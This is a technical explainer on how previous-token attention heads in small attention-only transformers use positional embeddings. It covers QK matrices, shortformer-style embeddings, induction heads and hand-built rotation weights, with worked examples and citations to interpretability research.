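# How previous-token heads attend by position in small attention-only transformers

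## Attention scores, positions and the previous-token head

A previous-token head is an attention head that puts most of its attention on the token just before the current one. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer, the neural network behind today's language models, that move information between tokens (words or pieces of words). Previous-token heads occur in both two-layer toy models and full-size language models. Their behaviour is one of the simplest forms of attention, so they are a good test of how much a person can learn from a model's weights without running it on text.

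This is easiest to try in an attention-only transformer, which keeps the attention layers of a standard transformer but drops the feed-forward (MLP) layers between them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed models of this kind with at most two layers. In one two-layer model, they found a first-layer head that attends mainly to the previous token and less to the current token and the token two back, and trained heads seldom attend to the previous token more exclusively than this.

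### How one attention head works

The model keeps a running vector of length $d_{model}$, called the residual stream, at each position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which is learned and is the same wherever the token occurs. Every head reads the stream and adds its output back in, and only the heads carry information from one position to another. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into predictions for the next token.

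Vectors here are rows. Let $z_i$ be the vector a head reads at position $i$. The head has learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, each of shape $d_{model} \times d_{head}$, and computes a query $q_i = z_i W_Q$, a key $k_j = z_j W_K$ and a value $v_j = z_j W_V$. The attention score of query position $i$ for key position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i k_j^T}{\sqrt{d_{head}}} = \frac{z_i\, W_Q W_K^T\, z_j^T}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

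Position $i$ attends to position $j$, and the offset is $i - j$, so the previous token has offset 1. The product $W_Q W_K^T$ is the QK matrix. It has $d_{model}$ rows and columns but a rank of at most $d_{head}$. In the typical model of Elhage and colleagues, which has 12 heads of 64 dimensions, the matrix is 768 by 768 with rank at most 64. They use column vectors, so they write the same matrix as $W_Q^T W_K$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$ keeps the scores moderate. Vaswani and colleagues (2017) point out in *Attention Is All You Need* that the dot product of two random vectors with unit-variance entries has a variance equal to the number of entries in each vector. They suspected that large scores push the softmax into regions where gradients almost vanish.

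Next comes the causal mask, which sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity wherever $j > i$, so that no position can draw on later tokens. The softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The head averages the values $v_j$ with these weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream. The scores alone determine which positions the head attends to, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it moves from them.

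Adding the same number $r$ to every score in a row does not change the softmax output, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $e^r$ (*Causal Optimal-Transport Attention*, 2026). The attention weights therefore depend only on differences between scores in the same row, which matters several times below.

### Why the model needs positions

If the residual stream holds only token embeddings, the two copies of "the" in "the dog saw the cat" have the same embedding and therefore the same key. When a head attends from "cat", both copies get the same score and the same weight. A previous-token head would have to give nearly all its attention to the nearer copy and almost none to the farther one, which no choice of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can achieve. Vaswani and colleagues concluded that a model without recurrence or convolution needs some injected information about order.

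The causal mask complicates this a little. It doesn't tell a position how the tokens it can see are ordered, but the number of visible tokens is a clue to position. In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) tested this effect in six-layer models with no positional information. They checked how often the vector at one position resembles a nearer vector more than a farther one. For raw token embeddings, this happened about half the time, which is chance. After a single attention layer, it happened between 80 and 99 percent of the time, in both trained and untrained models. The argument about the two copies of "the" is therefore strict only for the first layer, which is also where a two-layer model needs its previous-token head if a later head is to use the result.

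### Four terms in a first-layer score

The classic remedy gives every position $i$ a vector $p_i$ of its own, the positional embedding, and adds it to the token embedding $x_i$. Stacked as rows, these vectors form a matrix $P$ of shape $n_{ctx} \times d_{model}$, where $n_{ctx}$ is the longest sequence the model accepts. A first-layer head then reads $x_i + p_i$, and its score multiplies out into four terms, an expansion that Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, wrote down for BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions:

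$$\sqrt{d_{head}}\; s_{ij} = x_i W_Q W_K^T x_j^T + x_i W_Q W_K^T p_j^T + p_i W_Q W_K^T x_j^T + p_i W_Q W_K^T p_j^T$$

The names below put the query side first, as *DeBERTa* (2020), a later relative of BERT, does.

| Term | Formula | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| content-content | $x_i W_Q W_K^T x_j^T$ | the two tokens, wherever they stand |
| content-position | $x_i W_Q W_K^T p_j^T$ | the current token and the position of the key |
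| position-content | $p_i W_Q W_K^T x_j^T$ | the position of the query and the token at the key |
| position-position | $p_i W_Q W_K^T p_j^T$ | the two positions, whatever the tokens |

The position-position term involves no text. Computing it for every pair of positions at once gives an $n_{ctx} \times n_{ctx}$ table, the positional QK matrix:

$$P\, W_Q W_K^T P^T$$

Elhage and colleagues note that, with standard positional embeddings, the one-layer mathematics reduces to multiplying the QK matrix by the positional embeddings. This gives a table of scores with one entry for each pair of positions, or about 4.2 million entries for their models, which accept 2,048 tokens. In a previous-token head, the large entries lie on the sub-diagonal, one step below the main diagonal, where $j = i - 1$.

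Using this table in place of the full score ignores three terms, and whether that is safe depends on the head. Ke and colleagues plotted all four terms for a trained BERT and found the content-position and position-content terms close to uniform, as they had expected, because a given word can appear almost anywhere in a text. A term that is uniform along a row drops out of the softmax, so these two terms had little effect on attention in that model. This reasoning doesn't justify ignoring the content-content term, and a plot of one bidirectional model is weak evidence about causal models.

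Most transformers also apply layer normalisation, which rescales each residual vector before it reaches a head. The scaling factor depends on $x_i + p_i$ as a whole, so the sum no longer splits exactly. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, built an approximate split for the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and found that it typically moved about 5 percent of a head's attention to the wrong positions. All six heads in that test spread their attention widely, so the figure may not hold for a head that concentrates on a single token.

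### What biases change

Many implementations also add learned bias vectors, so that $q_i = z_i W_Q + b_Q$ and $k_j = z_j W_K + b_K$. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, multiplied this out:

$$q_i k_j^T = z_i W_Q W_K^T z_j^T + b_Q W_K^T z_j^T + z_i W_Q b_K^T + b_Q b_K^T$$

The two terms containing the key bias $b_K$ do not depend on $j$, so each adds the same constant to every score in the row, and the softmax cancels it. The term $b_Q W_K^T z_j^T$ varies with $j$, so the query bias can still affect the attention pattern.

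Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, confirmed the asymmetry on trained models. When they replaced every key bias in RoBERTa-large, a variant of BERT, with random numbers between −5 and 5, its accuracy on a sentiment task stayed at 96.4 percent. Doing the same to the query biases lowered it to 70.1 percent. The key bias cancels only if it is the same vector at every position, which is not the case if the model rotates its keys by position after adding the bias.

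For the positional reading, then, one can ignore $b_K$ but should replace $P W_Q$ by $P W_Q + \mathbf{1} b_Q$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. This correction adds one constant to each column of the positional QK matrix. In the softmax, the constant multiplies the unnormalised weight of that column's key by the same positive factor for every query. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) describes this effect as a per-token gate. A query bias can therefore make all later positions attend more to the first position. It cannot by itself produce a previous-token head, because the favoured column has to change with every row.

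### From positional QK matrix to positional pattern

Large entries on the sub-diagonal do not yet amount to attention. The scores still have to pass through the scaling, the mask and the softmax, and the result of those three steps is the positional pattern. Here is an invented positional QK matrix for four tokens and a head with $d_{head} = 4$:

| | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
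| Query 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Query 1 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Query 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Query 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

The matrix is symmetric: it scores the next token as highly as the previous one. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ turns the 8s into 4s and the 2s into 1s. The mask then deletes everything above the diagonal. For query 3 the remaining scores are 0, 1, 4 and 1, whose exponentials are 1, 2.72, 54.60 and 2.72, with a sum of 61.04. The previous token gets $54.60 / 61.04$, or 0.89. The other rows work the same way:

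| | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 0 | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| Query 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | – | – |
| Query 2 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.05 | – |
| Query 3 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.04 |

Without the mask, query 1 would have put 48 percent of its attention on each of the tokens beside it. The entries above the diagonal of a positional QK matrix therefore have no effect in a causal model, even if they look striking in a plot. Without the scaling, query 3 would have put 99.5 percent of its attention on the previous token, and the head would have seemed much sharper than it is. Query 0 has no previous token, so it can only attend to itself.

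The weight on the previous token also falls from 0.95 to 0.91 to 0.89, although its score is the same in every row. This is because the softmax denominator sums over more keys for later queries. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, identify this growing denominator as one reason attention weights depend on absolute position even when the scores depend only on the offset.

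A positional pattern shows how the head would attend if the other three terms were constant along each row, but in real text they vary. Gibson's derivation shows that, after the softmax, content multiplies each positional weight by a positive factor, and the row is then rescaled to sum to 1. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* bounds this effect: if the content part of every scaled score lies between $-B$ and $B$, the ratio of any two attention shares changes by a factor of at most $e^{2B}$ in either direction. With $B = 1$, the 89 percent in the last row could end up anywhere from 53 to 98 percent.

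### What the head is for

A previous-token head is useful because it copies information about the previous token to the current position, where later heads can use it. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. At "Lovelace", the previous-token head writes into the residual stream that the preceding token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer attends to "Lovelace", because the token before it was "Ada", and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. The induction head's keys come from the previous-token head's output, which is called K-composition. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) note in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that one-layer models have no induction heads, because the circuit needs heads in two different layers.

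Attention heads can carry out the first step of induction using position alone. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) gives a two-layer transformer with hand-specified weights in which the first-layer heads have content weights of zero. Each head copies the token at one fixed distance back, and the second layer matches on the copied tokens. In trained models, too, copying happens in earlier layers than matching. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) scored the 192 heads of a language model by the share of attention they put on the preceding position, among other measures, and found previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5 and all five induction heads in layer 12.

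### Where position can enter

The expansion into four terms assumed that the model adds positional embeddings to the token embeddings at the start. Vaswani and colleagues added fixed sine and cosine waves, and later GPT-style models added learned vectors. Position is then in the residual stream, where it is also available to the values and all later layers. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues use shortformer-style embeddings, which add sinusoidal vectors just before the multiplication by $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so position reaches only the queries and keys and stays out of the residual stream. Rotary embeddings (RoPE) rotate each query and key through angles proportional to its position instead of adding a vector, so there is no matrix $P$ to multiply.

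## Positional embeddings fed only to queries and keys

Feeding positions only to queries and keys began as a way to process long texts faster. In *Shortformer*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2020) wanted a language model to process a long text in short pieces and still use what came before each piece. If the model treats every piece separately, it has to predict the first tokens of each one from almost no context. Overlapping the pieces helps, but the model then processes the same tokens repeatedly. With pieces of 3,072 tokens, moving forward one token at a time cut the speed of their baseline from 14,700 tokens per second to 5.

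Caching the previous piece's vectors and letting the new tokens attend to them saves computation, but with standard positional embeddings the cached vectors contain outdated positions. Suppose each piece has three tokens, so the cached tokens take positions 1 to 3 and the new ones take positions 4 to 6. When the model moves to the next piece, the tokens from positions 4 to 6 become the cache and should now have positions 1 to 3, but their stored vectors still contain the old positions. Relative position embeddings, an earlier solution, slowed inference by 22 percent and needed 26 percent more parameters when Press and colleagues measured them.

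Their own solution was to leave positions out of the residual stream and add them at every layer, to the inputs of the queries and keys only. They called this position-infused attention:

$$\text{self-attention}(\text{key} = X + P,\ \text{query} = X + P,\ \text{value} = X)$$

For a single head this means

$$q_i = (z_i + p_i)\,W_Q, \qquad k_j = (z_j + p_j)\,W_K, \qquad v_j = z_j W_V$$

The model feeds positional embeddings only to queries and keys, and a head's output is a weighted sum of values, so the stored vectors contain no explicit positions. The model can therefore give a cached token whatever position the current context requires.

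On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the baseline had a perplexity of 18.65 (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better). Position-infused attention, with a cache and pieces of 512 tokens, lowered it to 17.85. The model also trained 55 percent faster and generated text nine times as fast. Most of the gain in perplexity came from the extra context, since the baseline reached 17.92 when run on overlapping pieces. Starting training on even shorter pieces lowered the position-infused model's perplexity to 17.47. Without the cache, its perplexity was 19.35, about 0.04 more loss per token than the baseline, so in this test position-infused attention was a slightly worse way to give the model information about order.

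### Why interpretability researchers adopted it

Interpretability researchers had little need for the cache. Elhage and colleagues, who used the sinusoidal version, said they chose the method because it rules out algorithms based on "pointer arithmetic", in which heads pass positions to one another, and, unlike rotary embeddings, does not distort the QK matrices.

TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying the internals of language models, offers a version of this method with learned embeddings, called "shortformer". Several small research models use learned embeddings in this way. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues studied one with two attention-only layers and eight heads per layer, trained on web text. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked one- and two-layer models of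 about three million parameters through training, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studied the two-layer model again. Another example is the two-layer model that students analyze in ARENA, an AI safety training course.

The choice depends partly on the method of analysis. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also trained two-layer attention-only models, but with rotary embeddings and layer normalisation. It studied them by changing activations while the model runs rather than by reading the weights, so it did not need the simplifications that make weights readable.

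### What changes inside the model

Ignoring layer normalisation, a first-layer head computes its queries and keys from $x_i + p_i$ with both standard and shortformer-style embeddings, so its attention scores are the same function of the weights. With standard embeddings, a first-layer previous-token head at position $i$ copies $(x_{i-1} + p_{i-1})W_V W_O$, a mixture of token and position, whereas with shortformer-style embeddings it copies only $x_{i-1} W_V W_O$, which is the same wherever the token appears.

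The schemes diverge further in the second layer. Take a model with one head per layer. With standard embeddings, the residual stream after the first layer is

$$z_i = x_i + p_i + \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(x_j + p_j)\,W_V W_O$$

A second-layer head can therefore get positional information from $p_i$ itself and from all the positional vectors that the first head copied in from elsewhere. Multiplying the second head's QK matrix by $P$ on both sides captures only the first of these sources. With shortformer-style embeddings, the stream is

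$$z_i = x_i + \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

and the model adds $p_i$ again just before computing the second layer's queries and keys. The same matrix $P$ enters every head directly, so the product $P W_Q W_K^T P^T$ has the same meaning at any depth.

Layer normalisation also causes less trouble, because Elhage and colleagues add the positions after it. If $\hat{z}_i$ is the normalised vector, the unscaled score is

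$$(\hat{z}_i + p_i)\,W_Q W_K^T\,(\hat{z}_j + p_j)^T$$

The attention score splits exactly into the four terms, whereas with standard embeddings the split is only approximate. The position-position term does not depend on the text.

Content still contributes to the attention scores under this scheme. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy* argues that the scheme makes it easier for a head without biases to learn a fixed attention pattern, because the positions go straight into the queries and keys. With positions in the residual stream, the head has to read from a subspace that holds positions and no content. This advantage is probably smaller than it sounds, since $W_Q$ multiplies the sum of content and position in both schemes, and the head still has to suppress the content. In the same paper, small transformers trained on a regression task with positions in the residual stream also learned previous-token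 heads.

Learned embeddings also take time to become useful. In the two-layer language model of *Loss Landscape Degeneracy*, setting the positional embeddings to zero made almost no difference until about step 900 of 50,000. By step 6,400 the embeddings lay roughly along a curved line in their 256-dimensional space, with 94.2 percent of their variance on a single axis. To favour the previous token by position alone, a head has to use the remaining 6 percent. If the positions lay in order along one axis, each query's positional scores would rise or fall steadily from the first key to the last, so they could peak only at the first token or the current one.

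### Pointer arithmetic

The algorithm that Elhage and colleagues wanted to exclude is a different way of building an induction head, and it needs no previous-token head. Suppose "Ada" stands at position 3, "Lovelace" at position 4 and "Ada" again at position 9, and the model has standard positional embeddings. The illustrated walkthrough *Induction heads* sets out this version alongside the usual one. It works as follows:

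1. At position 9, a first-layer head looks for an earlier copy of the current token and attends to position 3.
2. Its values contain positions, so it writes a transformed copy of $p_3$ into the residual stream at position 9. This copy is the pointer.
3. A second-layer head builds its query at position 9 from the pointer. Its QK matrix shifts the position by one, so the query matches the key at position 4.
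4. The head attends to "Lovelace" and raises the probability that it comes next.

With primes for the second layer's matrices, the part of the score that matters in the third step is

$$p_3\, W_V W_O\; W_Q' W_K'^T\; p_j^T$$

and it has to be largest at $j = 4$. Because the later head builds its queries from an earlier head's output, this is called Q-composition. The first step is also harder than it looks. The token at position 9 is "Ada" as well, so a match on content alone would give positions 3 and 9 the same score, and the head needs some positional term to keep it from attending to itself.

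The usual route uses a previous-token head, which does the shifting in the first layer, at position 4 instead of position 9. This route requires moving only token content between positions.

Shortformer-style embeddings block the pointer route at its second step. The first-layer head copies $x_3 W_V W_O$, a transformed embedding of "Ada", from position 3. Position 9 already holds the embedding of "Ada", so the copy doesn't indicate where the match was. Induction in a two-layer model with this scheme therefore normally depends on a first-layer head that attends backward by position, which makes these models convenient for studying previous-token heads.

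A model can still work out positions when positional embeddings are fed only to queries and keys. The causal mask alone gives clues to position, as Zuo and colleagues showed. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives a construction with no positional encoding in which the first transformer block recovers absolute positions and writes them into the residual stream. That block includes a feed-forward layer, which attention-only models lack. A head that spreads its attention evenly could still leave a trace of position, since the weight it puts on a BOS token (a special token at the start of the sequence) shrinks as the text gets longer. But a model that used recovered positions as pointers would need one layer to write them, another to copy them and a third to use them. *Induction heads* reports no known evidence that trained models do this.

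Even with the pointer route closed, induction does not reduce to a single simple circuit. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the minimal account of induction on their model. In this account, the induction heads take their queries and values directly from the tokens and their keys only from the previous-token head. The account scored 28.2 percent on a scale where 0 percent means doing no better than ignoring the induction heads and 100 percent means reproducing the model's loss on every example. When they let all the first-layer heads pass on those same tokens, the score rose to 48.6 percent. The induction heads in this model evidently used more first-layer heads, and more of the context, than the minimal account requires.

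### Do induction heads form more easily?

Neel Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens, added the shortformer option mostly because, in his experience, it helps models form induction heads. He is not entirely sure why, but he hypothesizes that standard embeddings allow two ways to form an induction head, through a previous-token head or through a pointer, while shortformer-style embeddings allow only one.

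The obvious test is to train the same model under both schemes, with the same data and random seeds, and compare when induction heads appear. No one seems to have published this comparison. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in a note to Olsson and colleagues that induction heads appear reliably in two-layer attention-only models, but the note doesn't compare positional schemes.

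Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. They trained a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer to complete pairs of tokens that had appeared earlier in the sequence. Its sinusoidal embeddings were in the residual stream, so the pointer route was available. Training still produced a previous-token head in the first layer and, in the second, a head that matched on the first head's output. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the same mechanism in another two-layer model, trained on synthetic pairs of items and labels. Pointer heads may simply be hard to learn, and *Induction heads* describes them as forming less easily. These results don't show whether having the pointer route available slows down the previous-token route.

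Other results of Musat and colleagues make such a slowdown plausible. Their model could answer some queries by memorising which tokens usually go together, and it learned to do this first. They proved that the gradient for the induction circuit then shrinks roughly in proportion to the share of queries that memorisation gets wrong. If memorised pairs answer 80 percent of the queries, the induction circuit gets about a fifth of the gradient it would otherwise receive. In three-layer models, where different pairs of layers can form an induction head, they also found that possible circuits compete and that the initial weights decide which one wins. A half-formed pointer circuit could slow a previous-token circuit in a similar way. This is a reasonable explanation for Nanda's remark, which is an experienced practitioner's observation, but none of these experiments tested whether these two circuits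 compete.

### What carries over to other models

Production language models do not use this scheme, and even Press, Smith and Lewis switched within a year to the linear attention biases of *Train Short, Test Long* (2021). Researchers chose shortformer-style models partly because they are easy to interpret, so a clear result in one may not apply to production models.

How much of this carries over to another model depends on its positional scheme. GPT-2 adds learned embeddings to the residual stream, so its first-layer heads can be read in much the same way, with some error from layer normalisation. In later layers, positions may have passed through the values of earlier heads, so multiplying by $P$ can miss some of the positional information a head uses. Rotary models keep explicit positions out of the values and the residual stream, which rules out the pointer route, but they have no matrix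 $P$ to multiply. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) found previous-token heads in large language models with rotary embeddings, so the behaviour does not depend on the shortformer scheme.

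## Writing a previous-token head by hand

One way to understand how a head finds the previous position is to write its weights by hand. The Transformer Circuits Thread, the site that published the framework of Elhage and colleagues, offers exercises for this. The reader first writes $W_Q$ and $W_K$ for a head that attends to its own position, then changes them so that it attends one position back, which makes it a previous-token head. The exercises use this as a step towards pointer arithmetic.

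### A head that attends to its own position

The exercises assume sinusoidal positional embeddings. With a single frequency of $a$ radians per token, the embedding of position $n$ is a point on a circle:

$$p_n = (\cos an,\ \sin an)$$

Each step along the text moves the point by the same angle. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both the identity matrix, the query is $p_i$, the key is $p_j$, and the score (before the division by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$) is

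$$p_i\, p_j^T = \cos ai \cos aj + \sin ai \sin aj = \cos(a(i-j))$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 at $i = j$, so the head attends to its own position.

In a real model, the cosine and the sine lie along two directions of a residual stream with hundreds of dimensions. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have these two directions as columns, so they keep only those two coordinates. The exercises give the head four-dimensional queries and keys, which is enough for the two frequencies with the largest amplitudes. If the token embeddings have no component along the four directions, content does not affect the scores.

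### Rotating by one step

To look one position back, the head needs the key at position $j$ to match the query at position $j + 1$. A rotation of the key does this:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} \cos a & \sin a \\ -\sin a & \cos a \end{pmatrix}, \qquad p_j R = (\cos a(j+1),\ \sin a(j+1)) = p_{j+1}$$

The second equation is the angle-addition formula, and it holds for every $j$ with the same matrix $R$. Setting $W_Q = I$ and $W_K = R$ gives

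$$s_{ij} = p_i\, p_{j+1}^T = \cos(a(i - j - 1)) = \cos(a(\text{offset} - 1))$$

The score depends only on the offset and peaks at offset 1. With $a = 1$, the QK matrix is

$$W_Q W_K^T = R^T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.54 & -0.84 \\ 0.84 & 0.54 \end{pmatrix}$$

Rotating the query back by one step, with $W_Q = R^T$ and $W_K = I$, gives the same product. The solutions in the Transformer Circuits Thread note more generally that multiplying both matrices by any common rotation leaves the head's behaviour unchanged. Only the product affects attention, so it makes no sense to ask whether a trained head rotates its keys or its queries.

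The same method works for other offsets. As Elhage and colleagues observe, moving along a sinusoidal embedding is a rotation, so the QK matrix can select any offset by rotating far enough. Rotating by two steps makes the head attend two tokens back. Rotating by half a step gives $\cos(a(\text{offset} - 0.5))$, which is the same for the current and previous tokens. One of their one-layer models has a head that attends to either of those two tokens, though they don't report its rotation.

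A head can attend two tokens back as easily as one, yet Elhage and colleagues seldom saw heads that do. They suggest that pairs of previous-token heads may already make such heads unnecessary. In another of the exercises, a first-layer head copies four numbers from the previous token. A second-layer head then copies four numbers from the previous token, including one that the first head had copied there from the token before it. Together, the two heads use seven eighths of their capacity for information from the previous token and one eighth for information from the token two back.

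Rotations are also nearly the only choice. Jane Street, a trading firm, published a derivation for schemes that multiply queries and keys by matrices that vary continuously with position. It assumes that scores depend only on the offset, so moving one step must have the same effect everywhere, and moving $n$ steps must equal $n$ single steps. The only matrices that satisfy this are built from rotations, exponential growth or decay, and some less familiar cases with polynomial terms. Exponential growth would make the most distant tokens the most important, which leaves mainly rotations and decays.

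### How sharply the head picks out the previous token

A frequency of 1 radian per token completes a full turn in about 6.28 tokens. Offset 7 is six steps past the peak, nearly a full turn, so its score is almost as high as that of offset 1. Adding a second pair of coordinates with a frequency of 0.1, also rotated by one step, adds a second cosine to the score:

| Offset | Frequency 1 | Frequency 0.1 | Sum |
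|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 1 (previous token) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 3 | −0.42 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.52 |

With only the fast frequency, the previous token scores just 0.04 higher than offset 7. Adding the slow frequency widens the gap to 0.21, because it separates positions to which the fast one gives nearly equal scores. The slow frequency barely separates the previous token from its immediate neighbours, since $\cos 0.1$ is 0.995, so the head relies on the fast frequency for that.

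These gaps are still too small for the softmax. Suppose the query is at position 9, so that ten tokens are visible, at offsets 0 to 9. Without any enlargement of the scores, the previous token gets only about a fifth of the attention. Multiplying all the scores by a constant widens the gaps:

| Multiplier | Attention on previous token, frequency 1 only | Frequencies 1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
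| 10 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

At a multiplier of 10, the single-frequency head puts 38 percent of its attention on offset 7. Adding a second frequency cuts that to 10 percent. The multiplier comes from the size of the weights and embeddings. The head in the exercises has $d_{head} = 4$, so the model divides its scores by 2, and $W_Q$ has to be 20 times as large to give a multiplier of 10.

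Two frequencies are not enough for long texts. The slow one completes a turn in about 63 tokens, just as the fast one finishes its tenth, so the scores nearly repeat, and offset 64 scores 1.99 out of 2. With a third frequency of 0.01, offset 64 scores 2.79 out of 3, which is further below the maximum, and the next near-repeat comes at about 628 tokens. The sinusoidal embeddings of Vaswani and colleagues have frequencies from 1 down to about 1/10,000, and a head with 64 dimensions has room for 32 of them.

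### A tie for second place

Each term in the score is a cosine that peaks at offset 1, and a cosine is symmetric about its peak. Offsets 0 and 2 therefore get the same score, however many frequencies the head uses. Once there are enough frequencies to suppress distant repeats, the current token and the token two back tie for second place. The causal mask removes the next token, at offset −1, which would otherwise tie with offset 3.

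This resembles the trained head that Elhage and colleagues described, which attended most to the current token and the token two back after the previous token. These two tie in the hand-written head because it rotates every frequency by the same single step. A trained head need not be symmetric, because a learned QK matrix can rotate each frequency by a different amount.

Breaking the symmetry can even help. Keep the fast frequency as it is, but rotate the slow one by eight steps in the opposite direction, so that the score becomes

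$$\cos(\text{offset} - 1) + \cos(0.1\,(\text{offset} + 8))$$

Over these ten tokens, the second term now falls steadily with distance. The previous token scores 1.62, the current token 1.24, the token two back 1.08 and offset 7 1.03. At a multiplier of 10, the previous token gets 97 percent of the attention instead of 87, while the current token gets 2 percent and the token two back 0.4 percent. Training could therefore favor weights that depart from the textbook rotation.

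### Why a low-rank matrix is enough

The ideal table of scores for a previous-token head would have ones on the sub-diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Over 2,048 positions, this table has rank 2,047. A head with 64 dimensions has a QK matrix of rank at most 64, and multiplying by $P$ on both sides cannot raise the rank, so the head can't come close to computing the ideal table.

This is an instance of a known limit. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) describes earlier work showing that a head with fewer dimensions than the sequence has positions cannot produce every possible attention pattern. Such a head can still produce previous-token attention because its scores don't have to be zeros and ones. Before the softmax, the right score in each row only has to exceed the others by a sufficient margin, and the others can take almost any lower values.

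Rank 2 is enough to put the largest entry in the right place. With a single frequency of $2\pi/2048$, 2,048 positions make exactly one trip around the circle, so no two coincide. Rotating the keys by one step then gives the previous token the highest score in every row that has one. However, its score exceeds its neighbours' by only $1 - \cos(2\pi/2048)$, or about 0.000005, so giving it 90 percent of the attention requires multiplying the scores by about 600,000. With more dimensions, the head can also use higher frequencies, which produce workable margins with weights of ordinary size.

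Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021), in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, proved a much more general result about which attention patterns a head can approximate when $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are fixed and only its input vectors change. For sparse patterns, where each row and column has a limited number of non-zero entries, the head dimension needs to grow only with the logarithm of the sequence length. To prove this, they compressed a full-sized table of scores by random projection, which roughly preserves the differences between scores in a row. The proof also covers causal attention.

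Their theorem explains why low rank is less of an obstacle than it seems, but its constants are large. For 2,048 positions, the formula requires more than 750 dimensions even with the loosest tolerances, so it guarantees nothing for a head with 64. The theorem covers arbitrary sparse patterns, whereas a previous-token head needs only one regular pattern, which the circle lets us construct directly.

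### Do learned embeddings allow the same trick?

The construction requires position embeddings for which the same rotation turns each position's embedding into the next position's. Sinusoidal embeddings have this property by design. Learned embeddings start out random, and the architecture doesn't require them to develop it.

In *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*, Farrell looked for such structure in a small model from TransformerLens with 1,024 positions. Farrell first computed the dot product of each pair of positional embeddings. For a typical position, the dot product falls as the distance to the other position grows, then begins to oscillate. The scores of the hand-written head that attends to its own position follow a broadly similar pattern because they are sums of cosines of the offset.

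Farrell then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The embeddings seem to form a helix when plotted along the first two of these directions. Farrell tentatively interprets this as a rotation from each position to the next, which would let a QK matrix use a similar transformation at every position to attend a few positions back.

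Position 0 is one of two exceptions. Its embedding has negative dot products with its neighbours, where other positions have positive ones. Farrell suggests this may be because of the BOS token or because position 0 has nothing earlier to attend to. In either case, the embedding matters for attention only as a key, and heads often attend to the first token, so it makes sense that training would make that key different.

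The embedding at position 1023, the last one, lies close to the origin of the plot. A lack of training could explain this. No later position can attend to position 1023, and the token it would predict lies beyond the end of the training sequence. If the loss leaves out that prediction, the embedding never receives a gradient. Farrell wondered whether the head rotates keys forward rather than queries back, but this is a less likely explanation because the two give the same QK matrix.

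Larger models have similar embeddings. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found a clear helix in eight of nine GPT-2 models and a weaker one in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 small, three directions explain about 90 percent of the variance, and positions 0 and 1023 are again outliers. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) plotted vectors from inside GPT-2 along every pair of the first six principal components and found a clear positional pattern in every pair, so the curve bends in more dimensions than a simple helix. Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of GPT-2's positional embeddings vary only moderately after the first 100 positions. The trick also requires similar lengths, because a rotation preserves length.

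Attention scores can peak at the previous token if positions lie on a curve, but not if they lie on a straight line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a related task, in which Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku has to decide where to break lines of a fixed width. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a point on a curve that lies mostly in six dimensions, and the line width as a point on a similar curve. The QK matrices of certain heads rotate one curve onto the other with a small shift, so a character count matches a slightly larger line width. These heads use the same method as the hand-written head, but their curves are learned and represent character counts and line widths rather than token positions.

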